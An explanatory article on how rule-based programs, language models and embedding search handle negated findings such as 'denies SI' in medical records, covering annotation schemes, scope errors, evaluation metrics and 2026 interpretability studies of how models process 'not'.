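# How language models handle negation and contradiction in medical records

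## What a denial in a medical record says

Clinical notes are the free-text part of a medical record, where doctors, nurses and therapists write down what a patient reported, what they found on examination and what they think is wrong. Much of this text records what the patient does not have, in phrases such as "no fever", "no chest pain" and "no thoughts of suicide". Linguists call this negation. Hospitals and researchers now run language models, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, on these notes to find patients for studies, answer questions about a chart or draft new notes. These tasks all go wrong if the software mistakes an absent symptom for a present one.

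Suicidal ideation (SI) means thoughts of ending one's own life, with or without a plan or intent. Mental health staff routinely ask about it and record the answer, whether it is yes or no. The following note is invented.

> Woman, 34. Brother brought her to the emergency department after an overdose of sleeping tablets this evening. Says she wanted to sleep. Denies SI, plan or intent. Overdose in 2019; told staff then that she had wanted to die. Mother died by suicide. Physical exam NAD. Suicidal behavior: none. Return if suicidal thoughts develop.

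A clinician reads this in a few seconds and learns a fair amount. The woman said tonight that she is not thinking of suicide, but she has taken an overdose, and her explanation for it may be incomplete. She tried to kill herself in 2019. Her mother died by suicide. The last line is advice. "Suicidal behavior: none" looks like a field from a form, so a careful reader would want to know what period the form covers. The note has no mention of alcohol, so the clinician can't tell whether the woman had been drinking or whether anyone asked.

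A search for words beginning with "suicid" returns three hits in this note: the mother's death, the form field and the advice. None of them describes what the woman is thinking tonight. The search also misses the denial because the clinician abbreviated it.

### Three readings of "denies SI"

The phrase can mean that the patient said no, or that the clinician talked to her and judged the thoughts to be absent. A reader can also take it to mean that she has no such thoughts. Strictly, the clinician has recorded only that she said no.

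In *Doctors' denial*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a contributor who had worked on a project to interpret the free text in patient records explains the verb "deny" as shorthand for a question about a symptom and a "no" from the patient. Writing "the patient hasn't experienced" instead would hide the fact that the doctor is passing on what the patient said, and "the patient doesn't report" would allow for the possibility that the doctor never asked. Patients also volunteer such statements, so a denial is best defined as a recorded statement that the patient, when asked or unprompted, said a symptom was absent.

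Outside medicine, "deny" often suggests that someone may be lying, as when a suspect denies a theft. Axios' *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (2022) reported on an analysis in the medical journal BMJ which argued that the phrase can sound doubtful of patients. One patient, shown a doctor's notes, objected: "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them." Clinicians don't use the word to express doubt, but the training data of a model that learned English mostly from the web probably contains the accusing sense far more often than the clinical one.

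The second reading needs evidence from elsewhere in the note, such as a risk rating or a sentence in the clinician's own voice. The third reading is an inference and can be badly wrong, since some people who die by suicide had earlier denied suicidal thoughts to a clinician.

FactBank, a 2009 collection of annotated sentences, records this distinction by labeling both what the author believes about an event and what the people mentioned in the text believe about it. Several later collections label only the author's belief, according to *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), a study of how well language models detect belief without training examples. Under FactBank's approach, "denies SI" would get one label showing that the patient holds that suicidal thoughts are absent and another showing that the clinician has not committed either way. A scheme that allows only one label would leave out one of these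 views.

A denial also differs from silence, where the record does not mention the finding. Silence about suicide may mean that nobody asked, or that somebody asked, heard "no" and didn't write it down. Databases easily lose the difference between denial and silence. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, notes that OMOP, a standard format for medical databases, excludes negated conditions from its table of conditions. Anyone who queries that table cannot tell whether a patient said no or was never asked.

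Some recent schemes for checking clinical text do mark missing information separately. For *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians labeled each statement as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed by the patient's record. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which compares notes with structured tables, distinguishes a table that contradicts the note from one with no relevant data, but classes both as "Inconsistent". The grading instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) treat "assessed" and "not assessed" as incompatible versions of a fact, just like "present" and "denied".

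### Cue, scope and assertion status

The negation cue is the word or phrase that negates, and the scope is the stretch of text it applies to. In the invented note, the cue is "denies" and the scope is "SI, plan or intent". The cue is usually easy to find, but it is harder to tell where its scope ends.

*Identifying Suicidal Adolescents from Mental Health Records Using Natural Language Processing* (Velupillai, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The patient denies wanting to die but has had suicidal thoughts." The scope of "denies" ends at "but", so the sentence denies the wish to die and affirms the suicidal thoughts. A program that applies "denies" to the whole sentence wrongly marks the suicidal thoughts, the more important finding, as denied.

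Lists cause the opposite error, in which a program treats a denied finding as affirmed. Kuhn and Eickhoff (2016), in *Implicit Negative Feedback in Clinical Information Retrieval*, quote a case report used in a search competition: "She denies smoking, diabetes, hypercholesterolemia, or a family history of heart disease." The cue "denies" negates all four items. An early program called NegEx marked a finding as absent if it came within six words after the cue. "Heart" is the ninth word after "denies", so that rule would treat heart disease as affirmed. Sometimes the cue applies to a neighboring word instead of the finding. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, give the example "This is not the source of the infection", where "not" applies to the source and the writer assumes there is an infection.

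Assertion status is the label an annotator or a program gives to a mentioned finding: present, absent, possible, conditional, historical, or about someone else. Label sets differ. *BRIDGE* (2025) lists six labels for the 2010 i2b2 task, a shared exercise on hospital notes, including one for hypothetical problems that the patient may develop but none for past problems. Stinard uses seven, with separate labels for the patient's history and the family's. Under Stinard's labels, the invented note contains an absent finding (SI), a historical one (the attempt in 2019), a family one (the mother's suicide) and a hypothetical one (the thoughts that would bring her back).

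The labels can be hard to apply in practice. Clinicians normally use "history of heart failure" to mean an active, chronic condition, but the phrase looks historical, and the program that Stinard used to label findings turned it into "heart failure is resolved". A physician's audit found 78 defective questions in the benchmark, 28 of them with errors of this kind.

Annotators also have to decide whose definition of "negated" to use. Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues (2016), in *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood*, collected 6,066 sentences containing "suicid*" from mental health records in south London. One of their examples is "low risk of suicide based on current mental state". A clinician may read this as negated because the patient is not at risk, but a linguist would not, because it has no negating word. Gkotsis and colleagues told their annotators to use the linguist's definition, and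 to mark mentions the same way whether they concerned the patient, a relative or a friend. Two annotators agreed on 1,218 of 1,244 sentences (98%), and the narrow question surely helped. By the same rules, the mother's death in the invented note counts as an affirmed mention of suicide.

### When a negated finding contradicts something

In a negation, the writer names a finding and marks it absent, as in "denies SI" (suicidal ideation). Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same person at the same time. "Denies SI" therefore contradicts another statement only if both concern the same person, the same time and the same construct, meaning the exact thing at issue, whether thoughts, a plan, intent or an act.

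In the invented note, the mother's suicide does not contradict the denial because it concerns a different person. The 2019 attempt does not contradict it either, since the woman can have wanted to die then and not now. Tonight's overdose comes closer because it involves the same woman at very nearly the same time, but it is an act, and she denied thoughts, plan and intent. Velupillai and colleagues' annotators likewise did not assume suicidal intent from an overdose, and left such mentions unmarked unless somebody had stated the intent. Though it falls short of a contradiction, the overdose is evidence against the denial, so a psychiatrist may well doubt her answer and would have good reason to ask again.

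The entry "Suicidal behavior: none" contradicts the 2019 attempt if the form covers her lifetime. If the form covers only this evening, whether the entry is correct depends on whether the overdose was a suicide attempt, which the clinician has not yet determined.

Which of the three readings someone adopts also affects whether they see a contradiction. Suppose the brother adds that she told him in the car that she wanted to die. Someone who takes the denial to mean that the thoughts are absent will see a conflict, but someone who takes it to mean only that she told the clinician "no" will not, because she could have told her brother something different. A model that finds no contradiction may be reading the record literally, and its answer may still be useless to the clinician, who wants to know whether the woman is safe.

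### The forms negation takes in notes

Most negations in medical notes use a few common words. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* examined 6,000 radiology reports and found 16,374 negations in sentence form, 95 percent of which began with "no", "without", "not" or "none". It found another 2,763 written with symbols or abbreviations, mostly a minus sign in brackets beside the finding. The negating word can also follow the finding, as in "aspiration pneumonia is unlikely", and in form fields such as "Suicidal behavior: none" it comes after a colon, with no verb.

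Other forms of negation have no separate cue word. In "afebrile", which means without fever, the negation is the prefix "a-". *Translational Morphosyntax* (Cohen, Goss and colleagues, 2017) found 6,763 words with a negative prefix in about half a million words of intensive-care notes. The acronym NAD, for "nothing abnormal discovered", negates whatever the examiner was looking for without naming any of it. Similarly, a reader of "normal chest x-ray" has to know what an abnormal one would have shown to know which findings it rules out. Annotators for *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) were asked to mark such inferences. When a daughter says her father has a good appetite and "has been maintaining weight", the annotators record weight loss as negated.

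Some phrases look negative but do not deny a finding. "No change in the patient's jaw disease" means the patient has jaw disease. *KneeTex*, a program that extracts findings from knee scans, makes an exception for "no further" because radiologists write "no further cartilage defect" after they have already described a defect. "Cannot be ruled out" contains "ruled out", a common cue for absence, but the full phrase means the finding is still possible.

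Researchers disagree about whether some phrases are negations. Chapman and colleagues included "to rule out" in their list of negation phrases, and it matched 932 times. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, classed "Rule out gallstones" as a query, and therefore not negated. They did the same with "No clear pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung), which many readers would take to mean that the patient doesn't have one.

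### How common negated findings are

In a classic study, Chapman and colleagues ran the NegEx program over 42,160 reports of ten types that physicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had dictated in July 2000. The program marked between 39 and 83 percent of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report, with the highest share in radiology reports. It marked chest pain absent in 85 percent of its mentions and pneumothorax in 98 percent, but nodules in only 14 percent. Seven phrases accounted for 90 percent of all negations, including 51 percent for "no" and 15 percent for "denies." "Denies" made up 21 percent of negations in emergency reports but close to zero in radiology reports, as one would expect, since radiologists mostly look at images and do not interview patients.

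Physicians checked 813 of the findings the program had marked absent and agreed with 791. But they used a broad definition of "absent" that included past conditions and future possibilities. Nobody checked how many negated findings the program had missed.

Newer counts are much lower. In *Next generation phenotyping using narrative reports* (2018), Garcelon, Neuraz and colleagues extracted 18.7 million terms for symptoms, diseases and the like from 3.9 million documents at a Paris children's hospital. Their program classed about 28 percent as negated. Su and colleagues had people annotate 2,800 random terms from American radiology reports and found about 14 percent negated. In the most recent count, by Stinard, 442 of 3,943 clinical facts (11.2 percent) from 43 patients at a Boston hospital were absent findings.

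The studies behind these figures used different vocabularies, documents and definitions of "negated", so the figures can't be read as a trend. The gap between Pittsburgh's radiology reports and those of Su and colleagues is too wide for a change in doctors' habits to be the likely cause, and probably comes mostly from what the researchers put in the denominator. Cohen and colleagues used the same method on two kinds of text. They counted five common negative words, including "denies", and found 111 per 10,000 words in intensive-care notes and 31 per 10,000 in journal articles on mouse genetics. About half of the sentences on suicide that Gkotsis and colleagues collected were negated.

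### The models and how researchers score them

NegEx and its descendants use hand-written rules to find a cue, work out its scope, and mark the findings within it. An encoder model is a smaller language model of the BERT type. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and a final layer converts those numbers into a label such as "negated". Researchers usually train it further on hand-labeled examples. A large language model (LLM) generates text, and a user can give it the task through written instructions alone, such as a request to list every symptom in a note with its assertion status. Researchers use the term loosely, and the "large language model" in the title of the paper by Su and colleagues is an encoder.

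Researchers compare any program's labels with those of human annotators and count the four possible outcomes. These are the counts for Gkotsis and colleagues' rule-based program, which classifies mentions of suicide as affirmed or negated.

| | Annotators: affirmed | Annotators: negated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program: affirmed | 2,782 | 331 |
| Program: negated | 159 | 2,794 |

These measures treat an affirmed mention as the positive case. Precision is the share of sentences the program called affirmed that really were, 2,782 of 3,113, or 89.4 percent. Recall is the share of truly affirmed sentences that the program called affirmed, 2,782 of 2,941, or 94.6 percent. Specificity is the share of all other sentences that the program did not call affirmed, 2,794 of 3,125, or 89.4 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which falls sharply if either is low, and comes to 91.9 percent.

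These scores can mislead because some studies treat the negated mention as the case to be found. The same table then gives a precision of 94.6 percent and a recall of 89.4 percent, the reverse of the figures above. A reader comparing two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

Precision also depends on how rare the cases are. Gkotsis and colleagues had nearly equal numbers of affirmed and negated sentences, but in the development set of Velupillai and colleagues, only 136 of 2,883 documents (4.7 percent) were positive for suicidality. If a program kept the recall and specificity from the table on 1,000 documents with that share of positives, it would correctly flag about 44 of the 47 positive documents and wrongly flag about 101 others, for a precision of roughly 31 percent.

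## Experiments on how language models compute negation

Precision and recall measure how often a program mislabels a finding, but they don't explain why. In 2026 several research groups examined the internal calculations of language models to see how a word like "not" affects them. They used short general-knowledge prompts and simple sentences, not medical notes. In most of these experiments, "not" nearly always shifted the calculations in the right direction, but often by too little to change the answer.

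### How researchers trace the effect of one word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers, typically around 30 in a small modern model. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's, so the state for "amphibian" can include the fact that "not" came before it. Units called neurons then update each state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to score every token that could come next.

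Researchers isolate the effect of "not" by writing two prompts that differ in only one word, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They run the model on both and save the hidden states. Any difference between the two runs comes from the changed word.

A difference between the two runs might not affect the answer, so researchers also intervene. In patching, they run the negated prompt but replace one component's output with its output from the other run. If the answer flips from "dog" to "frog", that component carried the effect of the negation. In ablation, they switch a component off and see how the answer changes. They can also use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers, to see which words score highest at that stage.

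### Sensitive to "not" and still wrong

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions on topics such as animals, foods, cities and software, and worded each one four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. They tested six open base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, of roughly 7 billion parameters each. Each prompt came with two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model was right if it gave the correct one the higher score. All figures in the table are percentages.

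| Model | Right on positive prompts | Right on negated prompts | Sensitive to negation | Right on negated prompts with late attention off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

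The models got 92 to 97 percent of the positive prompts right but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. A typical mistake was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

The sensitivity column shows how often the negation moved the two scores in the right direction, by any amount. If "frog" leads "dog" by five points after the positive prompt and by one point after the negated prompt, the model counts as sensitive on that pair even though its answer is still "frog". Sensitivity above 95 percent is therefore a fairly low standard. It rules out that the models ignore the word "not", but it doesn't show that they handle it well.

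The accuracy test also has a weakness, because a negated prompt has many right answers and the test checks only one. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores over several answers, accuracy on negated prompts was between 53 and 64 percent, so most of the gap remained.

Zhou and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers, which they call shortcut heads. These heads raise the score of words that usually go with a concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian", even when "not" comes before the concept. To switch them off, the researchers let the final token attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no content, from a chosen layer through to the end of the model.

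Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points in all six models, and accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to normal. But the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they reported results on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new prompts. Even at the best layer, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training to check whether a score near 50 percent on a choice between two answers meant that the model was guessing. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and leveled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50 percent throughout, so the early drop suggests that the model first learned a bias toward the associated word and only partly overcame it later.

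### Suppression and construction

A model could get from "an animal that is not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it first represents the negated phrase itself, so that "not a gas" becomes something close to "solid", and this representation then raises the scores of matching answers.

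Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process negation. In the early layers, attention heads copy "not" onto the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that word's state alone whether a negation came before it. Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the final token. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy. Switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy because the shortcut heads are there.

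The researchers then used the logit lens on the middle layers. The attention output favored "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", "America" when it negated "in Asia", and "inland" when it negated "located near the ocean". A second language model checked the ten most favored words at each of nine layers and found at least one word related to the negated phrase for more than 80 percent of the prompts. Words related to the original concept were among the most suppressed words for just over 30 percent of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct a representation of the negated phrase and suppress the original concept, but rely more on construction.

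That comparison is probably biased toward construction, because far more words fit "not biodegradable" than relate to "biodegradable", and the instructions let the judging model count "remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable". When the researchers inspected later layers by hand, they found readable components that promoted the negated concept in 8 of about 20 prompts.

The distinction could matter for a phrase like "denies SI". A constructed opposite is a stronger claim than the original words. For example, a place that is not in Asia need not be in America. If a model turned "denies SI" into something like "safe", it would go well beyond the patient's answer. Nobody seems to have checked whether models do this.

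### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied a more obvious failure, in which a model answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing collections covering facts, reasoning and pictures, negating one question in each pair with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They tested six open and two commercial models, this time in versions trained to follow instructions, and looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

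The models repeated their original answer in 37 percent (Gemma 3 27B, the best) to 71 percent (Llama 3.1 8B, the worst) of these cases. Of the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. When models changed their answer, the new one was almost always of the right kind, such as another city.

The results are harder to interpret because the questions are strange. Someone who saw "What is not the capital of Spain?" on a form might well assume a typing error and write "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues removed about 17 percent of their draft questions, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning, but their checks covered grammar and clarity and deliberately excluded whether anyone would ask such questions. Developers train commercial models to respond to what a user most likely wants, so that training may explain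 some of the repetition. Clinicians write "denies SI" every day, so that phrase doesn't have this problem.

Yoon and colleagues found two conditions that made repetition more likely. First, averaged over the six open models, the higher the probability a model had given its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. Second, each model tended to give the same answer to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals. This default answer usually helps by giving the model an alternative to its original answer. But when the question excludes the default answer, the model is much more likely to repeat it. This increase appeared in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question collection that the researchers compared.

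### The negation signal

To trace how "not" changes the model's answer, Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B. They swapped pieces of attention output between paired prompts and measured how far each swap moved the model back toward its original preference, with 100 percent being a full return. Very little of the effect went directly from "not" to the end of the prompt (1.3 percent). It first reached the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11 (15 percent). It then reached the final token from those words and from other words in layers 22 to 25 (22 percent for each route).

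Negation shifted the hidden state at the final token in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Individual shifts had an average similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift, where 1 means an identical direction. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, the model went back to its original answer in 42 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent without the subtraction.

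The signal sets off three changes in later layers:

- Some attention heads draw less on the word that leads to the original answer ("Spain"), which lowers the score of "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on the words that give the category, which keeps cities in play.
- A small set of neurons raises the scores of favored candidates such as "Paris".

This kind of intervention can be misleading because changing a model's state along some direction can alter its behavior even when the behavior does not normally depend on that direction. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, cites earlier work where this happened. Yoon and colleagues ran a test that partly guards against this problem. On 612 factual prompts, removing the signal brought back the original answer 57 percent of the time. When they also reset the later heads and neurons to their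 usual values under negation, without restoring the signal, the figure fell to 17 percent. The signal therefore seems to work through those components, at least in this model.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Subtracting the signal worked about as well in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen3.5 9B, it restored the original answer in only 12 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent without the subtraction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it had no effect at the layer used for this comparison but some effect at earlier layers.

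The same components were active when the model failed, but more weakly. One head's attention to the word leading to the answer fell from 36 to 9 percent in successful cases and from 38 to 17 percent in failed ones. Doubling the neurons' response to negation in the failed cases cut repetition from 100 to 59 percent, so a weak response explains many of the failures, though more than half persisted.

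### Training a stronger response

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method. For each pair of prompts, they take the scores the model gives to possible answers and exaggerate the change that negation already makes:

> target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

When β is 1, the target scores are the model's current scores on the negated question. The method picks the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original one by a set fraction of the original answer's lead. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. "Madrid" led by 4 points, so if the fraction is one half, "Paris" must lead by 2. That takes a β of 2, which gives "Madrid" 6 and "Paris" 8. A more confident original answer has a bigger lead, so it needs a bigger correction. The researchers then train the model to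 reproduce the target scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

After Gemma 3 12B was trained this way on one of the six collections, it changed its answer on 97 percent of the negated questions in that collection, up from 58 percent, and on 85 percent of those in the other five, up from 47 percent. Its average score on general ability tests fell by less than half a point. Two other methods changed more answers on the other five collections, but only a little over half of their new answers were of the right kind. Ordinary training on sample answers also did well at producing the right kind of answer, but it made the model rely on a few stock replies. The most common reply made up 61 percent of answers within a typical group.

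This method might not help much with medical notes and could conceivably do harm, because it trains a model to name an alternative to whatever the question excludes. The phrase "denies chest pain" in a note doesn't imply that the patient has some other pain, and a model that named one would be inventing a symptom.

### Where the two accounts differ

Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. both find that "not" affects the answer mostly through other words in the prompt, and that attention in the middle layers carries the effect to the final token. They also both find that models lower the score of the original concept or answer and raise the scores of alternatives.

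Zhou and colleagues think the part of the model that handles negation works, but separate shortcut heads then override it. Yoon and colleagues instead think the correction itself is at fault, because it is too weak or because it pushes toward an already high-scoring answer that happens to be the excluded one. These explanations can both be true. If association adds five points to the score for "Madrid" and negation subtracts four, a researcher can fix the answer by reducing the first number or increasing the second. Each group fixed many of the errors in its own test, but not all.

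Zhou and colleagues also conclude that construction matters more, while Yoon and colleagues conclude that models mainly suppress the original answer and favor stock candidates, largely regardless of which answer the question excludes. The different prompts may explain much of this disagreement. "Not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can build, whereas "not the capital of Spain" covers every other city and has no opposite. The models also differed, with one group using versions from before instruction training and the other using versions from after it.

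Negated clinical phrases can differ in whether they have an obvious opposite. "Not febrile" has one, a normal temperature, but "denies SI" (suicidal ideation) has none unless the reader infers "safe".

### Negation in translation

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested how six open models translate simple sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The translations kept the negation almost every time. Yoon and colleagues also tested four of these models, which repeated the excluded answer in 47 to 71 percent of cases. So a model that preserves negation when translating can still fail to act on it in another task.

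Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the internal source of this ability. They took 150 pairs of sentences in each language, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" with and without "not", and averaged the difference between the hidden states of each pair. They then added or subtracted this average difference while the model translated new sentences. With English sentences, adding it produced a negated translation in 87 to 99 percent of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77 to 95 percent. The difference computed from English also worked on the other languages, though adding negation succeeded in only about half of cases for the weakest combination. In three of the models, a single component found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many parts with only a few active at a time, worked nearly as well.

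The models sometimes translated a negated Chinese verb with an English word that has the negation built in, such as "unwilling". The researchers found 44 such sentences, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68 percent of them, for example from "unwilling" to "want". The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than the word "not", and it may also apply to words like "afebrile". But the sample was small, and the researchers did not set out to test negative prefixes.

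In one way, reading a denial is more like translation than like answering the capital-city questions, because the model has to preserve the absence and doesn't have to find a replacement. But translation is easier, since a model can translate the negation more or less word for word without drawing any conclusion from it.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that negation is processed in a similar place in GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model from 2019 with 12 layers. In tests on 12,000 pairs of sentences, the attention heads with the most influence on negation were in layers 4 to 6. The study also reports failure rates of between 25 and 100 percent, depending on the type of sentence, but these are difficult to interpret because it counts a failure whenever a target word is more likely after the affirmative sentence than after the negated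 one. If the target after "Paris is not the capital of" is "France", the word should become less likely, but this measure would count that as a failure. When the researchers switched off the same heads on an outside set of sentences, the average score barely changed, from 0.762 to 0.755, and it moved in the opposite direction to their main result.

### From test prompts to clinical notes

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to trace how a language model processes a clinical denial. The experiments above give reasons to expect certain errors, but they can't show whether or how often those errors occur in clinical notes.

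A model completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" must produce something that fits the description, whereas a model reading "Denies SI, plan or intent" must record that the patient denied three things. The closest equivalent of a shortcut error, marking suicidal ideation as present because the note mentions it, could plausibly occur. But many of the errors that Yoon and colleagues describe come from failing to retrieve an alternative from memory, and a model choosing between "present" and "absent" doesn't have to retrieve one.

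The experiments also used different wording from medical records. Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit markers such as "not", "no" and "cannot". None of the experiments used "denies" or tested whether a model distinguishes "the patient said no" from "the patient has no such thoughts". Researchers also need full access to a model to run these interventions, so what they know about how models compute negation internally comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. They have only the answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

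A clinical version would not be hard to design. Researchers could pair "Denies SI" with "Reports SI" in otherwise identical notes and ask the model, in separate questions, what the patient said and whether she is suicidal. They could then swap hidden states between the runs on the two notes. If one swap changed both answers, that would suggest the model treats the patient's statement and her actual state of mind as the same thing.

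The closest work looks for medical or psychological topics inside models. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models that predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die within 30 days, and matched roughly half of the resulting components to diagnosis codes. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) located self-harm concepts most clearly in the last 3 to 7 percent of a model's layers. A direction extracted from an early layer did not work in the late ones, so a researcher looking for a denial of self-harm would have to check layers at more than one depth.

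In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) examined classifiers that detect suicidal ideation in Reddit posts. They measured how clearly the models separated posts about a risk factor, such as family problems or a financial crisis, from unrelated posts. Adding artificial posts on rare topics to the training data made the models separate those topics more clearly. But "I'm suicidal" and "I'm not suicidal" are both about suicide, so a model can separate topics very well and still confuse the two statements.

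## Affirmed and denied findings in text similarity and search

Many search tools rank texts by how similar they are to a query. An embedding model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, and the tool returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Embeddings capture a text's topic well but are much worse at capturing whether a finding is present or absent, so a search for patients with suicidal ideation (SI) can return notes about patients who deny it.

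### How software compares two texts

An embedding model computes a hidden state for every token and then merges these states into one list, often by averaging them. The list typically has between a few hundred and 4,000 numbers. Software usually compares two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The software computes u · v by multiplying each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adding the results. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

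Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much the text concerns suicidal ideation (SI) and one for whether it affirms it. "Reports SI" might be (10, 1) and "Denies SI" (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. The second numbers are opposites, but they hardly affect the result because the first numbers are much larger. The individual numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, but topic seems to outweigh negation in much the same way.

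Part of the reason is that models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*). There may also be a geometric reason. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof about models that match images to text. If a sentence's embedding has to stay close to the embeddings of all its main words, it ends up being roughly their sum. That sum reflects which words are present but contains little information about how a word like "not" changes the others.

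### Measured similarities

In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models extract data from pathology and radiology reports. They needed an automatic way to compare the models' free-text answers with human annotators' answers, so they tried three embedding models on sample pairs. These are four of the pairs, with their cosine similarities.

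| Pair | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Evidence of tumour" / "No evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "Bladder" / "Head-and-neck" | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The medical model gave the opposite statements the highest scores, but it also gave 0.77 to two unrelated parts of the body, so its scores can't be compared directly with the other models'. Comparing scores within a column is fairer. Every model rated the two tumor statements as more alike than "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. Two of the three models did the same with the diabetes statements. These are a few hand-picked examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

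Spaanderman and colleagues chose the medical model for their scoring, so a program that wrote "No evidence of tumour" where the annotators had "Evidence of tumour" would have scored 0.96 out of 1. The researchers recommend fixed categories instead of free text wherever negation matters.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test on general English, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. The embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 23 percent of the pairs rated nearly equivalent and 52 percent of those rated roughly equivalent.

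### What a chart search returns

A researcher might search a hospital's notes for "patients with suicidal ideation" using software that embeds the query and ranks the notes by how close their embeddings are to it. "Denies SI, plan or intent" and "Reports SI since last week" are both about suicidal ideation, so they will probably rank close together, in an order that depends on details of wording. "Says her children would be better off without her" may rank lower, although a clinician would want to follow it up.

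A search that ignored negation and returned every sentence on suicide that Gkotsis and colleagues collected would have a precision of about 48 percent, even before sentences about relatives were removed. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* describes a similar problem with software that highlights keywords in radiology reports. Up to 40 percent of highlighted terms can be false positives, and clinicians may stop trusting the highlights.

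When a search for a finding also returns notes that deny it, the harm depends on the task. A clinician reviewing one patient's history may well want to see the denials. But some question-answering systems pass only the top few notes to a large language model. If those are all denials from routine visits, the model never receives the one note that affirms the finding, however well it handles negation.

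Keyword search doesn't solve this. BM25, a standard method, scores a text by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. "Denies suicidal ideation" contains both important words in the query, and "denies" adds nothing to the score because the query doesn't include it.

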